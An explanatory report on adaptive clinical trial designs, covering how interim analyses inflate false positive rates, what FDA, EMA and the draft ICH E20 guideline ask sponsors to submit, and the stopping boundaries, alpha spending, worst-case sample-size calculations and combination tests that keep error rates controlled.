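# Assuring adaptive clinical trial designs by simulation and formal proof

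## Adaptive trials and why looking early raises false positives

An adaptive clinical trial can change partway through, following rules its planners set before it began. For example, it may stop early because the drug already looks much better than placebo, or enrol more patients than first planned. Adaptive trials are appealing partly for ethical reasons, since fewer patients spend time on the worse treatment, and partly because they can cost less. If the drug works as well as hoped, one planned look at the data halfway through, with a common stopping rule, cuts the average number of patients by about 15%, according to FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the US drug regulator's advice to companies. The drawback is that every look that could end in a claim of success adds another chance for an ineffective drug to appear effective by luck, and the usual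 analysis doesn't account for this.

### What a confirmatory trial tests

A confirmatory trial comes late in a drug's development and supplies the main evidence for approving it. Investigators randomly assign participants to the treatment or to a control, which may be a placebo or the current standard of care. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups other than the treatment is due to chance.

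The null hypothesis is that the treatment works no better than the control. To test it, statisticians divide the difference between the groups by its standard error and usually call the result Z. If the treatment does nothing, Z approximately follows a bell curve centred on zero and exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials. If the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) declares success whenever Z exceeds 1.96, these results are false positives. Their rate is called the type I error rate, or false positive rate, and is usually limited to 2.5% for a one-sided test. Much of the older literature uses a two-sided 5% test instead, which also counts results below −1.96, where the treatment looks harmful.

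Power is the probability that the trial declares success when the treatment has a benefit of a stated size. Planners choose the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, pick a power such as 90%, and calculate how many participants they need. The calculation also depends on nuisance parameters, which are quantities the trial is not being run to learn. Examples are the response rate on control, if patients either respond or don't, and the standard deviation of the outcome, if it is a symptom score.

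Because of nuisance parameters, such as the control group's response rate, the null hypothesis covers many possible cases. A drug with a 10% response rate is no better than control if 10% of control patients also respond, and a drug with a 40% response rate is no better if the control rate is 40% or 45%. All such pairs of rates make up the null region. A design's false positive rate can vary across this region, and FDA uses "type I error probability" to mean the highest false positive rate. A type I error probability of 2.5% therefore means that the false positive rate is at most 2.5% everywhere in the region.

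### What an adaptive design may change

In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, released a draft guideline called *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on interim analysis, meaning analysis of the trial's own data before the trial ends. If a monitoring committee sees something unexpected and proposes a new protocol, the trial is not adaptive in this sense, because the change was not planned in advance. Nor is it adaptive if the planners react only to news from another study, because the change is not based on the trial's own data.

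ICH groups the common adaptations into five types. The named trials below are FDA's examples.

- Early stopping: PARADIGM-HF, which compared a new drug combination for heart failure with the older drug enalapril, had three planned interim analyses and stopped after the third, when the new treatment's advantage had crossed the preset boundary.
- Sample size change: in a trial of Eliprodil for severe head injury, the planners were unsure how patients on placebo would fare, and an interim estimate led them to go from 400 patients to 450.
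- Treatment selection: a trial of a nine-valent HPV vaccine started with three dose formulations and took one of them into its second stage.
- Population selection: a trial enrols all kinds of patients at first, then restricts enrolment to carriers of a genetic marker if the interim results favour them.
- Changed allocation: new participants get a better than even chance of joining whichever arm has had the better outcomes so far, a scheme known as response-adaptive randomisation.

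### The arithmetic of repeated looks

The simplest case is a trial that tests its data at the halfway point and again at the end, using the ordinary two-sided 5% test each time, and claims a difference if either test is significant. If the treatment does nothing, the chance of a false positive is about 8.3%, which is higher than the 5% for a single test but lower than the 10% you would get by adding the two risks.

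The guess counts some trials twice. If the halfway result is a false positive and the final result would have been one too, the trial has still made only one false claim. So the calculation has to subtract the overlap:

P(at least one significant result) = 0.05 + 0.05 − P(both significant) ≈ 0.10 − 0.017 = 0.083

The overlap is large because the final test reuses the first half of the data. Write Z₁ for the halfway statistic and Z\* for the statistic from the second half alone. With equal halves, the final statistic is

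Z₂ = (Z₁ + Z\*) / √2

which gives Z₁ and Z₂ a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, the value that *Understanding group sequential designs*, a tutorial for a statistics package, uses for this case. Suppose a useless drug gets lucky and reaches Z₁ = 2.3 at halfway. For the final test to pass 1.96 as well, the second half needs to contribute only about 0.47, and a useless drug manages that roughly one time in three. Had the two tests used entirely separate patients, a second false positive would have been a one-in-twenty event, and the combined rate would have been 9.75%.

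Another way to calculate the total error is to add up, over all looks, the probability of crossing the line for the first time at that look. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* defines the total error for a one-sided test this way. In the two-look trial, 5% of useless treatments pass at halfway, and a further 3.3% fail at halfway but pass at the end.

The false positive rate keeps rising with more looks, but by less each time. It reaches 14.2% at five equally spaced looks, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, which takes the figure from 1969 work by Peter Armitage and colleagues. The middle column of the table comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978), which rounds to whole percentages. The last column shows the rate for the same number of 5% tests if each one used new patients.

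| Number of looks | False positive rate, accumulating data | False positive rate, separate patients each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

As the number of looks grows without limit, the middle column also approaches 100%, so an investigator who keeps testing will eventually get a significant result even if the treatment has no effect. For the one-sided 2.5% test that regulators usually expect, the figures are about half the two-sided ones, at roughly 4.2% for two looks and 7.1% for five.

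The false positive rate for ten looks is close to 19%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used checklist for reporting trials, mistakenly gives this rate for five interim analyses. Even with a final analysis added to the five, the rate would be nearer 15%.

Pocock drew up the table because repeated analysis was already common. He had helped survey the organisers of 40 cancer trials, and 33 of them had analysed their results while the trial was running, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He also worked through the data of a real lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned five analyses. At the fifth, 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination had responded, against 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This would be significant if it were the trial's only test,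 but it is not significant here because Pocock's method requires a p-value below 0.0158 at each of the five analyses to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

### Which looks do the damage

Some interim analyses have little or no effect on false positives. An analysis that can only stop the trial for futility, meaning that the drug seems unlikely to succeed, removes chances to claim success and so cannot add false positives. The Eliprodil trial's interim analysis pooled all patients regardless of treatment. According to FDA, planned changes based on pooled data generally have little or no effect on the type I error rate, though trials that aim to show a drug is no worse than another by more than a set margin can be an exception.

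A design change that depends on which arm is ahead can raise the false positive rate even if the trial runs only one significance test, at the very end. Suppose a sponsor sets the size of the second stage after seeing the estimated effect. If a useless drug has done well by chance, a small second stage leaves the early results with most of the weight in the final analysis. If it has done badly by chance, a large second stage dilutes them. ICH warns that a sample size change based on the interim effect can more than double the error rate if the final analysis ignores it, whereas two unadjusted looks raise the rate by about two thirds. FDA points out that the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, is not enough to correct for this kind of change.

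Selection causes a similar problem. Suppose researchers measure the effect in the whole population and in a subgroup halfway through a trial, and continue with whichever shows the larger effect. If they then run an ordinary test that includes the early patients, the data they used to choose the group also count as evidence for the effect in it.

Changing the allocation of patients during a trial can bias the result for reasons unrelated to looking early. Suppose patients who enrol early are sicker than those who enrol later, perhaps because background care improves during the trial. If the control arm gets a larger share of the early patients than of the later ones, the treatment will look better than it is. ICH treats such time trends as perhaps the most worrying feature of response-adaptive randomisation.

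A design's operating characteristics are the properties it would show over many repetitions of the trial. They include the false positive rate, power, expected sample size and bias, and adaptation affects all of them. For example, a trial that stops early for efficacy tends to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is, so the ordinary estimate of the benefit is too high on average.

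### Several treatments, and strong control

Everything so far has concerned one null hypothesis. A trial with three arms (low dose, high dose and placebo) has two null hypotheses, one for each dose. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across the two.

Suppose neither dose works, the arms are equal in size, and the trial tests each dose against placebo at the one-sided 2.5% level. The familywise error rate is then about 4.5%. It is below 5% for much the same reason as before. The two comparisons share a placebo group, so when the placebo patients happen to do badly, both doses look good at once.

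A trial that keeps the familywise error rate at 2.5% when neither dose works can still exceed that rate when only one dose works. Suppose a trial runs a single 2.5% test of whether the two doses, taken together, beat placebo, and declares both effective if the test succeeds. When neither dose works, the familywise error rate is exactly 2.5%. But if the high dose works very well and the low dose does nothing, the combined test almost always succeeds, so the trial almost always declares the low dose effective.

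Strong control rules this out by keeping the familywise error rate within its limit under every combination of true and false null hypotheses. In this trial, the limit must hold when neither dose works, when only the high dose works and when only the low dose works. If both work, a false positive is impossible. Testing each dose at 1.25% achieves strong control because the two risks add up to at most 2.5%, but it reduces power. Adding an interim analysis that drops the weaker dose makes control harder, because the method must account for the two doses, the repeated looks and the selection together.

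### Who has to show what

The sponsor writes the protocol, chooses the adaptation rules and the analysis, and has to justify them. The regulator discusses the design with the sponsor beforehand and judges the results afterwards. While the trial is running, neither normally sees the results by treatment arm. Those go to an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews reports from a separate team of statisticians and recommends whether the trial should continue or change, and how.

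The secrecy matters because, if the new sample size depends on the interim effect, anyone who knows the rule and hears the new number can work out roughly how the drug is doing. Doctors who think a drug is failing may then stop enrolling patients. ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sample sizes, so that people can infer less from the number.

The committee can also use its judgement to depart from the planned rule. If the rule favours the higher dose because it looks more effective, but the interim data show an unexpected safety problem with it, the committee may reasonably keep the lower dose instead. Some statistical methods still control the error rate after such a departure, while others do so only if everyone follows the rule exactly. ICH generally recommends methods that allow departures, and says the protocol should stress adherence when a method depends on it.

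A sponsor has three ways to support the claim that its design keeps the false positive rate within the limit. A proof on paper derives the error rate, or an upper bound on it, from stated assumptions about the data, so it covers every point of the null region where those assumptions hold. A simulation runs the trial thousands of times with invented patients for whom the treatment does not work, and counts how many runs end in a false positive. A machine-checked proof states the design and its error bound in a formal language, so that a program such as Lean can check every step of the argument.

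## What regulators ask a sponsor to show

Regulators in the United States and Europe don't require a particular kind of evidence for the false positive rate. They accept a proof on paper where the design allows one, and they may accept a simulation, but a design that depends on simulation needs more justification. Their guidance on adaptive trials doesn't mention machine-checked proof.

Besides showing regulators the false positive rate, a sponsor has to explain why the trial should adapt and who will see the interim results, and report afterwards whether everyone kept to the plan.

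### The documents and their legal force

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, published a reflection paper on adaptive designs in 2007. EMA defined a design as adaptive only if its statistical method lets the trial change while keeping full control of the type I error rate. The agency also asked companies to compare the results from before and after each change, since a marked difference makes the combined result hard to interpret.

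In its 2016 guidance for medical devices, FDA asks sponsors to limit the chance of a wrong conclusion and to prevent operational bias, which arises when people learn about the interim results and run the trial differently as a result. A study of a device that poses a significant risk cannot start without FDA's approval, so the agency sees the adaptive plan before any patient enrols.

FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs for drugs and biologics lists in detail what a sponsor should submit before and after the trial. In 2020 the agency added guidance on how to consult it about complex innovative designs, including many whose error rates can be worked out only by simulation. FDA wants sponsors to discuss these designs with it early and to provide the trial design, analysis plan and simulations for that discussion.

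The European and American documents are not fully harmonised, as Rantell, Koch and Bretz noted in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (2025), a talk on behalf of the group drafting a common guideline, ICH E20. The guideline grew out of a concept paper from November 2019, according to Petavy and Rantell (2025), and ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025.

None of this guidance is law. According to FDA's notice at the front of ICH's draft, even the final version will not bind the agency or anyone else, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. US statutes and regulations are binding. They require substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and they allow FDA to put a late-stage drug trial on hold if its plan is clearly deficient for its stated purpose. A company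 that doesn't follow the guidance therefore has to persuade the agency some other way, and it would be rash to leave that until the trial is over.

### What to submit before the trial

ICH asks for six things before a confirmatory adaptive trial begins. For a trial that starts with two doses and a placebo, and may drop one dose halfway, they would come to roughly this:

- Rationale: why earlier trials left both doses in contention, and what the design gains and loses against the alternatives, including a design that doesn't adapt.
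- Adaptations: when the interim analysis takes place, which doses may continue, and the rule for choosing between them.
- Analysis: how the statisticians will produce the interim results, test the remaining dose at the end and estimate its effect.
- Responsibilities: who runs the interim analysis, who reviews it, who makes the recommendation and who decides.
- Confidentiality: who may see results by treatment arm, how the sponsor controls access, and what the hospitals will hear once a dose is gone.
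- Operating characteristics: the design's error rate, power and so on, with a full simulation report if simulation is critical to knowing them.

FDA's 2019 list for drugs is much the same as ICH's, so a sponsor that has prepared for FDA will already have most of what ICH asks for.

The sponsor should show in its rationale that the adaptive trial isn't a substitute for earlier work. If the sponsor never ran a proper dose-ranging trial, both doses being tested may be wrong, and the interim analysis can only pick the better of the two. ICH suggests that sponsors who want several adaptations first discuss whether they need more exploratory trials instead.

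Some details should stay out of the protocol because investigators read it. They could use a sample size formula, for example, to infer the interim effect, so the sponsor may keep the formula in a restricted document, such as a confidential appendix to the data monitoring committee's charter. The regulator still receives this document before the trial starts.

ICH says the sponsor should control the probability of a type I error (a false positive), at a threshold set in advance, for the test of the primary estimand (the precise treatment effect the trial is meant to estimate). It prescribes neither a figure for the threshold nor a particular statistical method. It also says that when a trial has several endpoints, the method that corrects for them must allow for the adaptation. Suppose a trial tests a secondary endpoint at the full 2.5% level whenever the primary endpoint succeeds. With a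 single analysis, the chance of a false claim on the secondary endpoint is at most 2.5%. If the primary endpoint can succeed at either of two analyses, there are also two chances to make a false claim on the secondary endpoint, and the overall probability can exceed 2.5% even though the sponsor has corrected the primary test for both analyses.

ICH also wants sponsors to consider other kinds of error. A trial that stops early for efficacy may have followed too few patients for too short a time to reveal harms, so the sponsor has to justify the timing of the first interim analysis on safety grounds as well. A trial that chooses between two doses should have a good chance of choosing the better one. ICH also expects sponsors to show that the primary estimate of the treatment effect has little or no bias.

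### When simulation counts as critical

ICH asks for the full simulation report when simulations are "critical for understanding the operating characteristics" of the design, but it doesn't define "critical". In its 2019 guidance, FDA is slightly more specific and asks for a detailed report when simulation is the main or only way the sponsor evaluated the design. As a workable test, simulations are critical if nothing else in the file supports the claimed error rate.

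A trial with one interim analysis and a standard stopping boundary usually passes this test easily, because theory gives the error rate. The sponsor might simulate only to see how slow enrolment would affect the trial's length. For a trial with four doses that changes its allocation after every few patients, there may be no usable formula. Small trials fall in between, because the theory may be sound but hold only for large samples. ICH lists checking this among the uses of simulation.

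ICH expects additional justification when a sponsor relies on simulation to show that a design controls its type I error rate. Nobody can simulate every point of the null region, "even in the simplest trial designs", so some doubt about the highest possible type I error rate remains however many trials the sponsor simulates.

### What the simulation report must contain

ICH lists eleven items:

1. The questions the simulations are meant to answer.
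2. The designs and analyses compared. One should be a benchmark whose behaviour statisticians already understand, such as a fixed or group sequential design (one that can stop early at planned looks).
3. The operating characteristics measured.
4. Existing knowledge behind the scenarios, with data or references.
5. The parameter values simulated, with a clinical argument that they cover the plausible range.
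6. The method for generating patients' data and the number of repetitions, with reasons for both.
7. The software and, if the sponsor wrote its own, the code, with comments, instructions for running it and the starting seed for the random numbers.
8. Overall results and conclusions, including how the proposed design performed in each scenario.
9. Examples of single simulated trials that adapted in different ways and reached different conclusions.
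10. Anything that limits the interpretation, such as uncertain assumptions.
11. A clinical discussion of how far the results answer the original questions.

Simulation evidence about the false positive rate depends mostly on the parameter values and the number of repetitions. ICH suggests that 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario may be needed, and that fewer may be enough for power. The single-trial examples let a clinician check the rule without reading any code. For instance, one might show the trial doubling its sample size after an interim result that any doctor would call hopeless, a flaw that the average over 100,000 trials could hide.

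ICH's list omits evidence that the code does what the protocol describes, such as a second program written independently. A reviewer who reruns the sponsor's code with the sponsor's seed will get the same results, including any errors caused by bugs. ICH also doesn't explain how a regulator should treat a simulated rate of 2.55% when the limit is 2.5%. The excess could be a real breach or just Monte Carlo error (the uncertainty from running a finite number of simulated trials).

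### How far a trial may depart from its planned rule

The data monitoring committee's freedom depends on the statistical method. The table lists the ICH draft's position on the most common decisions.

| Decision | Room to depart from the plan |
|---|---|
| Stop for futility | Wide, if the futility rule is non-binding |
| Stop for efficacy | The timing of a look may shift if the method allows it; the criteria for stopping must be set in advance |
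| Change the sample size because of the interim effect | Wide, if the final test combines the stages with weights fixed in advance |
| Choose a dose or a population | Wide, with a suitable method, among candidates named in advance |
| Change a survival trial using other data on patients still in follow-up | None, unless the sponsor uses a special method |

Departing from a planned futility rule can push the error rate over the limit. Stopping for futility removes some false positives, so a sponsor can make the efficacy boundary slightly easier to cross and bring the total error rate back up to 2.5%. The futility rule is then binding, because if the committee lets a trial continue when the rule would have stopped it, those false positives return and the error rate exceeds 2.5%. With a non-binding rule, which ICH recommends, the sponsor sets the efficacy boundary as if no trial would stop for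 futility, so the committee can use its judgement.

Survival trials are harder because their stages share patients. Someone who enrols in the first stage and is alive at the interim analysis may die in the second. If the committee looks at tumour growth in these patients when it decides how large the trial should be, its decision depends on information about the second stage's results, because tumour growth helps predict who will die later. According to ICH, this can raise the error rate even if the final test is designed for adaptive trials. One remedy is a fully specified rule that uses only the primary endpoint and that nobody may override. Another is to define the stages by when patients enrolled, with the length of follow-up or the number of events for each stage fixed in advance.

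ICH wants a clear rule in the plan even when the method doesn't require the committee to follow one. The sponsor has to assume some rule to calculate power or expected sample size, and the committee needs to know what it is agreeing to. The sponsor should also outline in advance what might justify departing from the rule.

### What to submit afterwards

When the sponsor applies to market the drug, ICH wants all the original plans again, together with an account of the number and timing of the interim analyses, their results, the decisions that followed and the date the sponsor first saw which treatment each patient had received. If anyone departed from the plan, the sponsor has to explain why and what it did to limit the effects. The application should also include the minutes of the data monitoring committee's open and closed meetings and report any known breach of the rules on access to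 data.

Comparing the trial before and after the interim analysis may be the most informative part. Suppose the drug beat placebo by eight points among patients who enrolled before the analysis and by two points among those who enrolled later. Chance could explain the gap, especially if the stages were small, but the interim result may also have leaked and changed which patients doctors were willing to enrol. ICH therefore asks the sponsor to report notable changes in patients' characteristics, enrolment, adherence and dropout as well as in the results.

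A trial that stops early tends to keep collecting data while statisticians clean the interim data and the committee arranges to meet. The sponsor should then report both the interim result and the result from all the data, and investigate any difference between them that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The final estimates, confidence intervals and p-values should account for the adaptation.

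### The status of E20 in December 2026

ICH guidelines go through five steps. A working group reaches consensus (Step 1), ICH endorses a draft (Step 2), regulators consult the public and the group revises the text (Step 3), the ICH Assembly adopts the final version (Step 4), and each region puts it into effect (Step 5). E20 reached Step 2 in June 2025. FDA issued the draft in September 2025, marked "Not for implementation", and the Federal Register notice set a 60-day comment period.

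The Assembly has met three times since then. In November 2025, E20 was among the drafts out for consultation, according to *ICH*, GMP Publishing's news page on the council's work. In June 2026, the Assembly adopted only one guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists the guidelines on which working groups had reported good progress, and E20 is not among them.

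E20 was probably a draft in early December 2026. The latest ICH meeting took place in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. The next day ICH announced that it had adopted Q1, a guideline on how to test whether drugs stay stable in storage, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. Neither RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, nor GMP Publishing mentions E20 in its summary of the announcement. However, GMP Publishing writes that ICH announced Q1 "among other things", so the announcement may have covered E20 too.

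Until E20 is final, the existing regional guidance stays valid. A sponsor planning a drug trial should work from FDA's 2019 guidance for the US market and EMA's 2007 paper for Europe, while monitoring the draft. Once adopted, E20 would quickly carry weight in some places. The Swiss regulator regards a guideline as the state of the art in science and technology once it reaches Step 4, according to Swissmedic's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*. The text may change before adoption, particularly the part on Bayesian methods, which ICH describes as not fully harmonised.

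### The dispute over the draft

Drug companies and EU industry groups objected in comments to EMA that an adaptive design appears to take more effort to justify than a non-adaptive one, though industry praised the ICH E20 guideline overall (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

ICH's draft guideline treats adaptive and fixed trials unequally. ICH asks sponsors for a "clear and compelling justification" for adapting, including a comparison with non-adaptive designs, but does not ask sponsors of fixed trials to explain why they don't adapt. Fixed trials carry risks too. If the planners guess the control group's response rate wrongly, the trial may be too small to detect a real benefit, and by the time this is clear it is too late to enrol more patients. ICH counts protection against such wrong guesses as an advantage of adaptive designs.

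Regulators are cautious for reasons beyond the false positive rate. If news leaks that the drug is doing poorly and doctors begin to enrol different patients, ICH considers the effects "impossible to adjust for", whereas a statistician can correct a badly chosen test after the trial if the data are sound. ICH also worries about using a single trial as a whole development programme, because the sponsor loses the chance to consider one trial's results before designing the next. A trial that ends early also provides less information about safety.

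These reasons apply much more to some designs than to others. ICH accepts that a carefully planned early-stopping rule with an independent committee may add minimal uncertainty, while adapting several features may add a great deal. A short justification ought to be enough for the simple case, and saying so in the final guideline would answer much of the complaint. Other comments in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* include requests for more worked examples and for explicit recognition of platform trials, which test several treatments under one continuing protocol. Examples would help most in clarifying the undefined word "critical".

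Berry Consultants, a statistical firm that specialises in adaptive trials, has a different objection, which is that a focus on type I error neglects the effective treatments that trials miss. At 80% power, a trial misses a real benefit of the planned size one time in five, while a useless drug succeeds at most one time in forty. ICH tells sponsors to check for adequate power but sets no fixed limit on the chance of missing an effective treatment. One argument for this imbalance is that a company already has strong reasons not to miss its own effective drug and much less reason to worry about a false positive, so the regulator concentrates on the error that the company might neglect. The argument is weaker for rare diseases, where even a motivated company may not find enough patients for high power.

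### A checklist for reviewers

Before the trial:

- Has the sponsor explained why this trial should adapt, and compared it with a fixed design?
- Has the sponsor listed every permitted change, with the timing of each look, the candidate doses or populations, and the smallest and largest sample size?
- Does the claimed error rate come from a theorem or from simulation? If from a theorem, do its assumptions hold for a trial of this size?
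- Does the error control cover all the treatments and endpoints as well as the repeated looks?
- If simulation is critical, are all eleven items in the report, do the scenarios cover the plausible nuisance parameters, and does the code run?
- What happens to the error rate if the committee overrides the rule? If it can rise, does the protocol stress that the committee must follow the rule?
- At the earliest possible stop, will enough patients have had enough follow-up to judge safety?
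- How biased is the planned estimate of the treatment effect?
- Who can see results by arm, and could anyone else infer them from a change to the trial?

After the trial:

- Did the interim analyses take place as planned, and has the sponsor explained every departure?
- Did the patients, the running of the trial or the treatment effect change after an interim analysis?
- Do the committee's minutes and the data access records agree with the sponsor's account?
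- Do the reported estimates, confidence intervals and p-values allow for the adaptation?

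## Designs whose false positive rate can be proved on paper

For several common adaptive designs, a theorem gives the false positive rate or an upper limit on it, so the sponsor doesn't need simulation to show that the rate is low enough. A computer may still have to evaluate an integral, but it can do so to any desired precision, without Monte Carlo error. The weak point is the assumptions, since many of these results hold only approximately in small trials and nearly all are problematic in survival trials.

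### Stopping boundaries

If a trial tests its data halfway and again at the end, using the usual threshold of 1.96 each time, a useless drug succeeds about 4.2% of the time. The planners therefore need higher thresholds, c₁ at halfway and c₂ at the end.

As before, Z₁ is the halfway result, Z\* is the result from the second half alone, and the final result is Z₂ = (Z₁ + Z\*) / √2. If the drug does nothing, Z₁ and Z\* are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Suppose the halfway result is x, which is below c₁, so the trial continues. It then fails at the end if Z\* is below √2·c₂ − x. Averaging over x gives the probability that a useless drug never succeeds, and the planners set this to 97.5%:

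∫ φ(x) Φ(√2·c₂ − x) dx = 0.975, over all x below c₁

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(y) is the probability that a draw from it falls below y. This single equation has two unknowns, so many pairs of thresholds satisfy it. Pocock's method uses the same threshold, 2.178, at both looks. The O'Brien-Fleming method sets c₁ to √2 times c₂, which gives thresholds of about 2.80 at halfway and 1.98 at the end.

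Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early, but a drug that finishes with Z₂ = 2.05 fails under his method and succeeds under O'Brien-Fleming. Pocock's method uses about 1.5 percentage points of the permitted 2.5% false positive rate at the halfway analysis, while O'Brien-Fleming uses about 0.3.

With more looks, the calculation repeats the same step. It relies on independent increments, meaning that the data added since the last look are independent of all earlier data. For three O'Brien-Fleming looks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, an online textbook chapter, gives thresholds of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00. The largest possible sample is 1.6% bigger than in a trial with a single test, and the average sample is about 20% smaller if the drug works as planned. In an example from *Lecture 7 Intro Clinical Trials*, five looks raise the maximum from 190 patients per group to 196.

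### Alpha spending

These thresholds assume that the looks happen on schedule, but a committee may meet when 45% or 60% of the data are in. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, deals with this. The planners choose a function that sets how much of the 2.5% the trial may have used by any given fraction of its data. The statisticians then calculate each threshold at the time of the look.

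The simplest spending function is a straight line. Halfway through the trial, the function allows a false positive probability of 1.25%, so the first threshold is 2.24. If the committee meets at 60% instead, the function allows 1.5%, and the threshold is 2.17. The final threshold uses whatever remains.

A group sequential test assumes that the timing of its interim analyses does not depend on the estimated treatment difference. *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) discusses trials that had to move their interim analyses, and notes that the test can exceed its error rate if this assumption fails. For example, a committee violates the assumption if it sees Z₁ = 2.1 and therefore decides to look again next month rather than next year.

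### The worst case for a changed sample size

A similar problem arises when the sponsor sees the interim effect, changes the size of the second stage and then runs the ordinary test at 1.96. The highest possible false positive rate in this case has an exact formula.

Let z be the threshold and let the second stage have r times as many patients as the first. The ordinary final statistic is (Z₁ + √r·Z\*) / √(1 + r). If the interim result is x, a useless drug therefore succeeds with probability

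1 − Φ((z√(1 + r) − x) / √r)

Now suppose someone chooses r after seeing x, always to make this probability as large as possible. There are three cases:

- If x is negative, the best choice is an enormous second stage that swamps the bad start. The probability of success approaches α, the nominal error rate.
- If x is above z, the best choice is to add nobody. Success is certain.
- If x is between 0 and z, the best choice is 1 + r = (z/x)². The probability of success is then 1 − Φ(√(z² − x²)).

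The first case contributes α/2 to the overall error rate, because half of all useless drugs start below zero, and the second contributes α. For the third, plot Z₁ and Z\* as the two coordinates of a point. The drug succeeds if the point lies in the upper right quarter of the plane, outside a circle of radius z and to the left of z. The whole of that quarter outside the circle has probability exp(−z²/2)/4, and the part to the right of z accounts for α/2 of it. So the total is

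α/2 + α + exp(−z²/2)/4 − α/2 = α + exp(−z²/2)/4

For a nominal rate of 2.5%, this maximum is 2.5% + 3.66%, or about 6.16%. *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) gives the same figure and credits it to Proschan and Hunsberger (1995).

Most of the increase in the false positive rate comes from interim results just short of significance. If the interim z-score is 1.8, a drug with no effect has a 17% chance of success when the second stage is as large as the first, and a 22% chance when it is only a fifth as large.

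If the ratio of patients between the arms can also change, the worst-case false positive rate rises to 10.6%, and with two treatments and no correction for testing both, it reaches 17%. No real trial would reach these rates, because the worst rule sometimes requires an infinite second stage, and the cases with changing ratios also require the experimenter to know the true average outcome on control. Still, a sponsor can't tell a regulator that its own rule is harmless just because it isn't the worst one.

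The same calculation shows when adding patients is safe. Once r passes the value that makes a false positive most likely, every extra patient makes one less likely. If the planned second stage is already past that point, enlarging it can't raise the error rate. The second stage is past that point when the trial has at least a 50% chance of success, assuming that the effect seen so far is the true one. Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size*, traces the proof of this 50% rule to a 2004 paper and discusses later work that extends the safe region below 50%. The ordinary test is then valid, but only if the committee never enlarges the trial outside the safe region and never shrinks it.

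A sponsor could also keep the ordinary test and use a stricter threshold that covers the worst case. Graf and colleagues give examples in which the second stage could be up to twice the size of the first. With the stricter threshold, these trials needed 17% to 20% more patients per group to reach 80% power. Graf and colleagues recommend adaptive tests instead.

### Combination tests

The ordinary test fails because it weights the two stages by their sizes. If the second stage's size depends on Z₁, so do the weights. The inverse normal combination test fixes the weights before the trial starts:

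1. The planners choose weights w₁ and w₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1, usually in line with the planned stage sizes.
2. After the first stage, the statisticians calculate a p-value, p₁, from its patients and convert it into Z₁ = Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁).
3. The committee changes the second stage in any way it likes, for any reason.
4. The statisticians calculate p₂ from the new patients alone and convert it into Z\* in the same way.
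5. The trial succeeds if w₁Z₁ + w₂Z\* is above 1.96.

Step 4 matters most. If the drug does nothing, p₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the second stage has 50 patients or 500. This is true whatever happened in the first stage, so Z\* follows the standard bell curve and is independent of Z₁. Because the weights are fixed, the weighted sum of Z₁ and Z\* follows the same curve and exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of these trials. The proof doesn't depend on an adaptation rule, so the committee doesn't need one.

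*Confirmatory Adaptive Designs* (König and Posch, 2017) works through a trial that planned 40 observations. The first 20 gave a p-value of p₁ = 0.0727. The second stage was then increased from 20 to 30 observations and gave p₂ = 0.0376. The corresponding Z values, 1.46 and 1.78, combine with equal weights to give 2.29. This exceeds even 2.178, Pocock's threshold for a trial that could also have stopped for success at halfway.

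König and Posch combine the two p-values by multiplying them instead. A trial succeeds at halfway if p₁ is at most 0.01, or at the end if p₁p₂ is at most c. The false positive rate is 0.01 + c·ln(1/0.01), which equals 2.5% when c is 0.00326. Here p₁p₂ is 0.00273, which is below c, so the trial succeeds under this rule too.

Critics usually object that fixed weights treat patients unequally. Suppose a trial plans two stages of 100 patients and enlarges the second to 300. Each second-stage patient then counts only 58% as much as each first-stage patient, although their data are equally informative. Graf and colleagues mention critics who consider this a breach of basic statistical principles, and others who think adaptive designs offer little that a group sequential trial doesn't. If the sponsor knows at the start that it could afford 400 patients, a group sequential trial of that size with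 an early look at the data is often the simpler choice. The combination test is better when the sponsor can't predict what it might need to change.

### The conditional error principle

The combination test is one case of a more general idea. At the interim analysis, the statisticians calculate the conditional error, which is the probability that a useless drug would go on to succeed under the original plan, given the data so far. The committee may then replace the rest of the trial with any other plan that gives a useless drug no higher a chance of success.

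For example, suppose a trial has a single final test at 1.96 and Z₁ is 1 at the halfway point. The conditional error is then 1 − Φ(1.96·√2 − 1), or 3.8%. The sponsor can design a new second stage of any size and test the new patients alone at the 3.8% level. The overall error rate is the average of the conditional error over all interim results, so it can't rise if no conditional error rises.

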